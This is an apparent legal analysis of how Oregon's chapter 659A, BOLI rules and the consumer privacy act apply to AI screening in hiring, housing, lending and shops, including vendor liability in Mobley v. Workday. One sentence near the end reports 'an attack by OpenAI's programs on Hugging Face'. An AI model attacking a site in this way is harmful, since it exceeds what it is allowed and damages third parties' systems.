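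The best argument for BOLI's reading is the hiring statute's dress code provision. ORS 659A.030 does not prohibit an otherwise valid dress code if, among other things, the code does not have "a disproportionate adverse impact" on a protected class. That condition would make little sense if adverse impact could never violate the section. An employer could reply that legislators mentioned effects only for dress codes and meant all other violations to require intent.

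BOLI's authority to make rules also helps the applicant. Chapter 659A defines "unlawful practice" to include violating a rule BOLI's commissioner adopted to enforce the chapter. In *Meltebeke* (1993), the Court of Appeals held that BOLI had the power to adopt another rule on workplace discrimination, about religious advances. But OAR 839-005-0010 describes the evidence BOLI needs in an investigation, and an agency cannot use such a rule to create liability that the statute excludes.

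The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3310* (2017) could have settled the point by defining discrimination throughout chapter 659A to include any act "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". The current statute does not contain that definition. An employer can argue that legislators declined to adopt an effects test. An applicant can respond that the official summary said the bill "confirms" that such claims are available, which implies they already existed. Neither argument carries much weight, because bills fail for many reasons.

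A job applicant's case is stronger than a mortgage borrower's because BOLI has a rule that directly addresses the issue, and the dress-code provision supports it. Employers can expect BOLI to investigate an unintended disparity, though they could still contest the legal theory in court.

### Age and the application form

Some Oregon laws restrict what an employer can ask, so intent hardly matters. Since 26 September 2025, an employer or employment agency may not request or require an applicant's age, date of birth, or dates of attendance or graduation before completing an initial interview. If there is no interview, the ban lasts until a conditional job offer. The Oregon Bureau of Labor and Industries' *Legislative Updates* describes two exceptions, for information needed to confirm a genuine occupational qualification or to comply with another law.

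Employers therefore need to remove graduation-year fields from the first application form, even optional ones, which still request the information. They should also check vendors' default forms. Software that asks for a transcript at this stage could cause the same problem, because transcripts normally include dates of attendance.

The ban doesn't stop applicants from volunteering dates on a résumé or expressly forbid a tool from reading them. A ranking model could learn to favour recent graduates. If it did so because the employer wanted younger staff, the employer would be discriminating because of age. If nobody intended the preference, the applicant would have to rely on the adverse-impact theory. Legislators also did not define "initial interview" in this provision, so it is unclear whether a recorded video interview assessed only by software would end the ban.

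As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3187* (2025) provided that "because of age" may include salary, length of service or pension status when an employer uses them "in correlation with or as a proxy for age". The reference to correlation could have mattered a great deal for machine learning, because models find correlations that nobody chose. According to Seiler's *HB 3187 A Staff Measure Summary* (2025), a House committee removed this wording before approving the bill by four votes to three. The deletion does not make it lawful to use a proxy deliberately, but it leaves applicants without an express provision on accidental proxies.

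Other sections of chapter 659A affect application software in a similar way. Employers may not seek an applicant's salary history before making an offer that includes pay. Most employers may not require applicants to disclose criminal convictions before an initial interview. ORS 659A.320 also restricts the use of credit history in employment, with exceptions, so an employer cannot simply use the kind of credit score that a landlord buys.

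### Public accommodations

ORS 659A.400 defines a public accommodation as any place or service that offers goods, services, lodgings, amusements, transportation or similar benefits to the public. The definition also covers services that public bodies provide, but excludes prisons and "distinctly private" clubs, among others. ORS 659A.403 entitles everyone to full and equal service without discrimination "on account of" race, sex or another listed trait.

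An online business can qualify as a public accommodation. In *Harrington v. Airbnb, Inc.* (2018), three Black women challenged Airbnb's requirement that guests supply a photograph, which hosts could see before accepting a booking. Judge Michael Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held that Airbnb's booking platform qualified even though Airbnb did not own the homes, because it offered a booking service and admitted members almost without selection.

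Simon also held that a plaintiff must prove discriminatory intent. He relied on the words "on account of" and on earlier decisions, including the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Klein* (2017), which required discrimination to be "because of" or "by reason of" the protected trait. That wording requires a causal link but does not obviously require a conscious purpose. The Ninth Circuit's *Vejo v. Portland Public Schools* (2019) cited *Harrington* and described intentional discrimination as central to ORS 659A.403. *Vejo* is unpublished and not precedent, and federal courts do not have the final word on Oregon statutes.

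Under Oregon Administrative Rule 839-006-0340, *Discrimination Theories*, discrimination by a public accommodation against people with disabilities "need not be intentional to be unlawful". The rule applies essentially the same adverse-impact test as BOLI's hiring rule. BOLI's general discrimination rules have separate theories for employment, housing and career schools, but none for public accommodations. No Oregon authority appears to allow an adverse-impact claim against a shop or service based on race, sex or any other trait except disability.

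The intent requirement also complicates hiring cases. "On account of" and "because of" mean much the same thing, so an employer could argue that Simon's reading applies to ORS 659A.030 too. An applicant would have to rely on features of employment law that the public accommodations law lacks, particularly the dress-code provision and BOLI's rule.

### A store's face-matching system

Suppose a store uses a facial recognition system to compare shoppers with photographs of suspected shoplifters, and guards ask everyone it flags to leave. In one year the system wrongly flags 40 of 20,000 visits by Black shoppers (0.2%) and 40 of 80,000 visits by white shoppers (0.05%). Black shoppers face four times the risk of a wrongful removal, but under *Harrington* that disparity alone would not be enough to prove unlawful discrimination.

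Even if the store knew about the disparity and kept the system, that would not necessarily be enough. Airbnb made a similar argument about its photographs, and Simon accepted that a complaint needs more than knowledge of a discriminatory effect. But he let the case continue because the plaintiffs also alleged that Airbnb had knowingly enabled discrimination to keep hosts' business, and that its reason for the photographs was a pretext. Airbnb said a photograph helped show that a guest was "reliable, authentic, and committed to the spirit of Airbnb". The plaintiffs replied that a person's face does not show any of those things.

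Shoppers could look for similar evidence. If the store said it kept the system to prevent theft but its records showed that matches almost never identified a thief, a court might doubt that explanation. The guards' conduct could also matter. In *Williams v. Thant Co.* (2004), which Simon discussed, a nightclub's owners knew that bouncers were enforcing a rule against baggy trousers in a way that discriminated against Black customers. The court allowed a trial on whether the owners intended to discriminate. A store whose guards ejected Black shoppers after weak matches but ignored equally weak matches of white shoppers would face a comparable claim.

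A shopper with a disability would not need evidence of intent. If the system wrongly flagged people with facial paralysis at a significantly higher rate, and guards removed one of them, that person could rely on BOLI's adverse-impact rule.

### Car loans

Oregon's housing law does not cover a bank's model for car loans if the loans are not secured by a home. The bank is probably still a public accommodation when it invites anyone to apply, since the definition covers services of every kind. *Harrington* took the elements of a claim from *Allen v. U.S. Bancorp* (2003), a case against a bank, but this does not establish that public accommodations law covers every loan.

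A bank might compare itself to the custom home builder in *Parsons v. Henry* (1983), who negotiated each contract after a bidding process and did not offer services to the public. The comparison might work for a large business loan with individually negotiated terms, but it seems weak for a standard car loan with an online application.

Coverage would help a borrower whom the bank rejected because of race, but it would not clearly help one rejected because the model had learned to mark down certain neighbourhoods, unless there was evidence that the bank intended the result. Without that evidence, the borrower might have to turn to federal credit law.

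Age could be a more immediate problem for the bank, because lenders may include it deliberately. In *Dalbeck v. Bi-Mart* (2021), the Oregon Court of Appeals held that a public accommodation may not treat customers aged 18 to 20 differently unless a statute authorises it. A model that deducts points because an applicant is 19 makes that distinction. The bank would need to identify a statute that permits the deduction, even if younger borrowers default more often.

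## Who is responsible and who can enforce the law

A business that uses an AI system to choose tenants, borrowers or employees (the deployer) is responsible for those choices, even if another company built the system. Oregon's definition of an employer, for example, covers anyone who engages employees "directly or through an agent", so a company that leaves its hiring to a contractor is still the employer. A vendor's promise to cover discrimination claims determines which company ultimately pays, but the applicant can still sue the deployer.

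Whether the vendor is also liable is much less certain. The Oregon Department of Justice's guidance warns that both developers and deployers of AI may be liable to consumers under trade practices law. Its only example of discrimination is a company that uses a mortgage system, and it does not mention the system's supplier.

### Vendors under Oregon law

Applicants have the most legal options against a vendor in housing cases. ORS 659A.421(2) applies to any "person", not only to landlords, and it forbids making a home unavailable because of a protected trait. If a landlord always follows a screening company's "decline" recommendations, the company arguably makes homes unavailable itself. The effects test in ORS 659A.425 might also cover the company directly, if a court accepted that the company "applies" a screening criterion when it scores a tenant. A court declined to dismiss a comparable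 federal claim against SafeRent at an early stage.

A vendor with less influence over the decision might still violate ORS 659A.421(2)(f), which forbids assisting someone else in violating the section. The section bans discrimination in home loans, so this provision could cover the supplier of the mortgage system described in the guidance, even though the supplier makes no loans. However, the opening words of subsection (2) seem to require that the assistance itself be "because of" a protected trait, so the supplier could argue that it sold the software to make money, not because of anyone's race.

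For employment, ORS 659A.030(1)(h) forbids "any person, whether an employer or an employee" to aid or abet an act that chapter 659A prohibits. A vendor could argue that "whether an employer or an employee" limits the ban to those two groups. An applicant could answer that "any person" includes vendors. The applicant's reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because the ban covers aiding any act the chapter prohibits, including acts by landlords and shops.

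ORS 659A.406 separately prohibits aiding or abetting discrimination by a public accommodation. Anyone who violates it is jointly and severally liable with the business, so a customer could collect the full damages from either one. For example, the supplier of a store's face-matching system could have to pay the whole award if it aided or abetted the store's discrimination.

Neither the housing provision nor the employment provision specifies what a vendor must know to be liable. In law, "aid and abet" normally means knowingly helping, so a vendor with no reason to suspect a problem would have a good defence. The defence would be much weaker if the vendor's own tests had shown that its tool screened out women at 1.5 times the rate of men and the vendor kept selling it unchanged. Liability is harder to determine for a vendor that never tested its tool. If courts required actual knowledge, vendors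 would be legally safer not testing, which is a reason for courts to accept less than that.

These bans also depend on a violation by the deployer. If a violation requires intentional discrimination by the deployer, and only the vendor knew what the software was doing, there may be no violation for the vendor to have aided.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal judge in California discussed this gap in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on vendor liability. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer had rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

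According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed his adverse-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Federal anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. She contrasted this with software that merely applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way".

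She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that it found candidates for employers. She dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law, but allowed Mobley to amend it.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

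Oregon's definition of an employer is less useful for closing this gap. The federal definition includes agents, while Oregon's covers a person who engages employees "through an agent", which describes the company the agent acts for. Lin's argument from the federal text therefore does not apply to Oregon's, though an Oregon court could still read chapter 659A broadly to serve its purpose.

Oregon's definition of an employment agency might help more. It includes "any person undertaking to procure employees or opportunities to work". A tool that only screens people who have already applied probably falls outside it, for the reason Lin gave. But Workday also offers a product called Fetch, which *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes as suggesting individuals for open jobs. The vendor of such a product looks much more like someone undertaking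 to procure employees. If it qualified as an employment agency, ORS 659A.030(1)(e) would forbid it to classify people, or refuse to refer them, because of a protected trait.

In May 2025 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action on age discrimination, which let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join. Workday could still argue later that the applicants' situations were too different for a joint case. In July 2025 Lin included in the collective applicants whom employers had scored with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

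Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive. The order decided only which claims could continue, and Bussing summed it up as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

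The ruling of 22 June 2026 could be the most useful for people in Oregon. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported the ruling, and *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the California claims survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that California law could apply to conduct in California wherever the injured worker lived, and that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. An Oregon applicant rejected by a tool that a vendor runs from California may therefore have a claim against the vendor under California law, even if Oregon law offers none.

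### How a complaint proceeds

A person who suspects discrimination can complain to BOLI or go straight to court. The Oregon Legislative Assembly set different deadlines and penalties for each setting:

| Setting | Deadline for a BOLI complaint | Deadline for a lawsuit | Civil penalty BOLI can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (ORS 659A.030) | 5 years | 5 years | None |
| Housing and home loans (ORS 659A.421) | 1 year | 2 years | Up to $11,000, $27,500 or $55,000 |
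| Public accommodations (ORS 659A.403) | 1 year | 1 year | Up to $1,000 per violation, if BOLI's commissioner filed the complaint |

The process at BOLI starts with a signed, written complaint that names the business and describes what it did. BOLI must notify the business within 30 days, or within 10 in a housing case. It must also begin investigating a housing complaint within 30 days. Under the statute, the commissioner "may" investigate other complaints, so a rejected job applicant is not guaranteed an investigation.

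The commissioner can subpoena documents and testimony, and can add other parties to the complaint during the investigation. An applicant who knew only the employer's name could therefore end up with a case against the vendor too.

If investigators find substantial evidence of discrimination, BOLI issues a finding and normally tries to settle the case. If settlement fails, the commissioner prepares formal charges and holds a hearing. A business that loses may have to pay the complainant's actual damages, change its practices and report on its compliance. In a housing case, either side has 20 days after receiving the charges to choose a court trial instead. BOLI then pursues the case for the complainant at no cost.

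BOLI generally has one year to make its finding, except in public accommodations cases and in housing cases where meeting that deadline is impracticable. Housing penalties are limited to $11,000 for a first violation, $27,500 if the business has one other adjudicated violation in the previous five years, and $55,000 if it has two or more in the previous seven.

A person can sue without first complaining to BOLI. In hiring cases, however, suing first rules out a BOLI complaint about the same matter, and complaining first can shorten the time left to sue. Suppose an employer's tool rejects an applicant on 1 March 2026, and the applicant complains to BOLI that September. If BOLI finds no substantial evidence a year later and sends notice of the right to sue, the applicant must sue by September 2028, even though the five-year limit would otherwise run until March 2031. If BOLI instead finds substantial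 evidence, or never investigates, the applicant has until 2031.

In a hiring or housing lawsuit, the court may award compensatory damages or $200, whichever is greater, as well as punitive damages. It can also order the business to hire someone. Back pay covers at most the two years before the person filed the complaint or lawsuit. The court must award reasonable attorney fees to a customer who wins a public accommodations case under ORS 659A.885(8), which makes smaller claims easier to bring.

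### The attorney general's powers

Under ORS 659A.825, the attorney general can file a complaint with BOLI without waiting for a victim to come forward, if they have reason to believe that anyone has committed an unlawful practice under chapter 659A. The attorney general can also choose to have the matter heard in circuit court. In housing cases, the attorney general can file a complaint before the discrimination has happened.

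ORS 659A.885(9) adds a stronger power in housing cases. The attorney general or BOLI's commissioner may sue on behalf of the people affected when there is reasonable cause to believe that a business is engaged in a pattern of resistance to housing rights or that a group of people has been denied those rights. The second ground suits AI models because a single model can cause a whole group to be refused housing without anyone deliberately resisting the law. The court can award damages and a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one.

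Legislators did not explain how to count violations. In the earlier rental example, the landlord's first model refused 110 voucher holders. The maximum penalty would be $50,000 if that were one violation, or $10.95 million if each refusal counted separately. A court might well choose the lower figure, since BOLI's own penalties rise only after earlier adjudicated violations.

This power covers rights under both federal and Oregon housing law. In the guidance's mortgage example, Oregon's statute may not cover unintended bias, but the attorney general could bring a federal adverse-impact claim even if federal agencies would not.

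The guidance mentions none of this. It does not mention BOLI either, so a reader who believed that a model had discriminated against them would not learn where to complain. A business would not learn that the attorney general can sue over the kind of conduct in the example.

### Proving a pattern from one rejection

In the hiring example from the previous section, a tool screened out 72 of 120 women. At the men's rate it would have screened out 48, so the disparity accounts for 24 of the rejections. None of the 72 women could tell from her own rejection whether she was among the 24, or even that there was a disparity.

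Mobley overcame this problem at the start of his case because he had applied so many times. Lin inferred from the number and timing of his rejections, and from the alleged bias in the training data, that he might have been rejected for something other than his qualifications. Someone who has applied for one apartment or one mortgage can't make that argument.

The figures can be hard to get even during a lawsuit. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman and colleagues report that she considered it privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler ordered Workday to produce federal workforce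 filings about its own staff, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

The plaintiffs had trouble finding out which employers used the software. They wanted to let applicants pick the companies they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected, and Lin had it give the list to an administrator instead, according to HR Dive.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. This may encourage more testing, but it could keep the best evidence of what a vendor knew from the people who need it. A company that wanted to rely on its tests in court would probably have to disclose them. Workday kept its privilege partly because it had mentioned its bias testing only outside the lawsuit.

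BOLI's subpoena power could help an applicant who can't afford this kind of litigation. If investigators obtained every application and score from a deployer, they could calculate the disparity without needing the deployer's privileged analysis.

### What the privacy act adds

The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act lets people opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's economic circumstances or behaviour. The guidance lists decisions about housing, education and lending as examples. Orrick's *Oregon*, a law firm's summary of the state's AI laws, adds employment opportunities, insurance and health care.

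People can also ask to see the data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. This could help a tenant whose low score comes from someone else's eviction record. It would not help if the data was accurate but the model weighted it in a way that harmed voucher holders.

An applicant can opt out in time only if they know that a company uses profiling. Someone who learns about the model from a rejection can only opt out of future profiling. Opting out also doesn't help other applicants or show how the model treated them.

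The act also requires companies to complete a data protection assessment before they use personal data for profiling or other activities that pose a heightened risk to consumers. A good assessment could help a lender find a disparity before it uses its model to refuse anyone. If the attorney general obtained the assessment, it could also be evidence of what the lender knew. But the guidance does not describe any right for applicants to see these assessments.

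Each violation of the privacy act can carry a penalty of up to $7,500, according to Orrick. But a lender could follow the privacy rules, honouring every opt-out and completing its assessment, and still use a discriminatory model. Applicants would still need chapter 659A or federal law to challenge the discrimination.

### Federal retreat and Oregon's response

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the US Justice Department to stop using the adverse-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The order instructs federal agencies, but it does not repeal the federal statutes that private plaintiffs rely on or bind BOLI or Oregon's courts. Just over three weeks later, Lin certified the age collective in *Mobley* on an adverse-impact theory.

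Applicants have still lost important help from federal agencies, which could investigate for free and collect figures on other applicants. In Oregon that work now falls mainly to BOLI and the attorney general. Their powers are strongest in housing, where BOLI must investigate and the attorney general can sue for a whole group. They are weaker in hiring, where BOLI can decline to investigate and cannot impose a civil penalty.

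Congress can override an Oregon statute, but a president cannot repeal one by executive order. In September 2026, Rosenblum's successor, Dan Rayfield, joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress for AI safety rules. *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Rayfield asking for standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act". The announcement focuses on safety and security, including an attack by OpenAI's programs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools.

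If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, chapter 659A would survive, because the chapter's bans apply however a business makes its decisions. If Congress barred states from applying *any* law to AI systems, a landlord might be liable for rejecting voucher holders by hand but not for using software that rejected them.

Rayfield does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the guidance. Morrison Foerster, another law firm that tracks state AI laws, still listed it in May 2026, along with the same statutes Rosenblum's lawyers had covered.

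Oregon's legislators have passed new AI rules since Rosenblum issued the guidance, but Orrick's summary, also from May 2026, lists no Oregon statute on algorithmic discrimination. The new law it lists covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that people might mistake for a person. From January 2027, users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In 2025, legislators made more modest changes to chapter 659A. Besides restricting questions about age, they rewrote the deadlines for suing after a BOLI complaint and barred employers from making agreements with job applicants that shorten the time limit for claims BOLI can enforce. An employer therefore cannot use its online application form to cut the five-year limit to six months. Legislators changed the chapter again in 2026. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's 2025 edition mentions those changes but does not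 include them, so businesses and applicants should check the current text before relying on a deadline.
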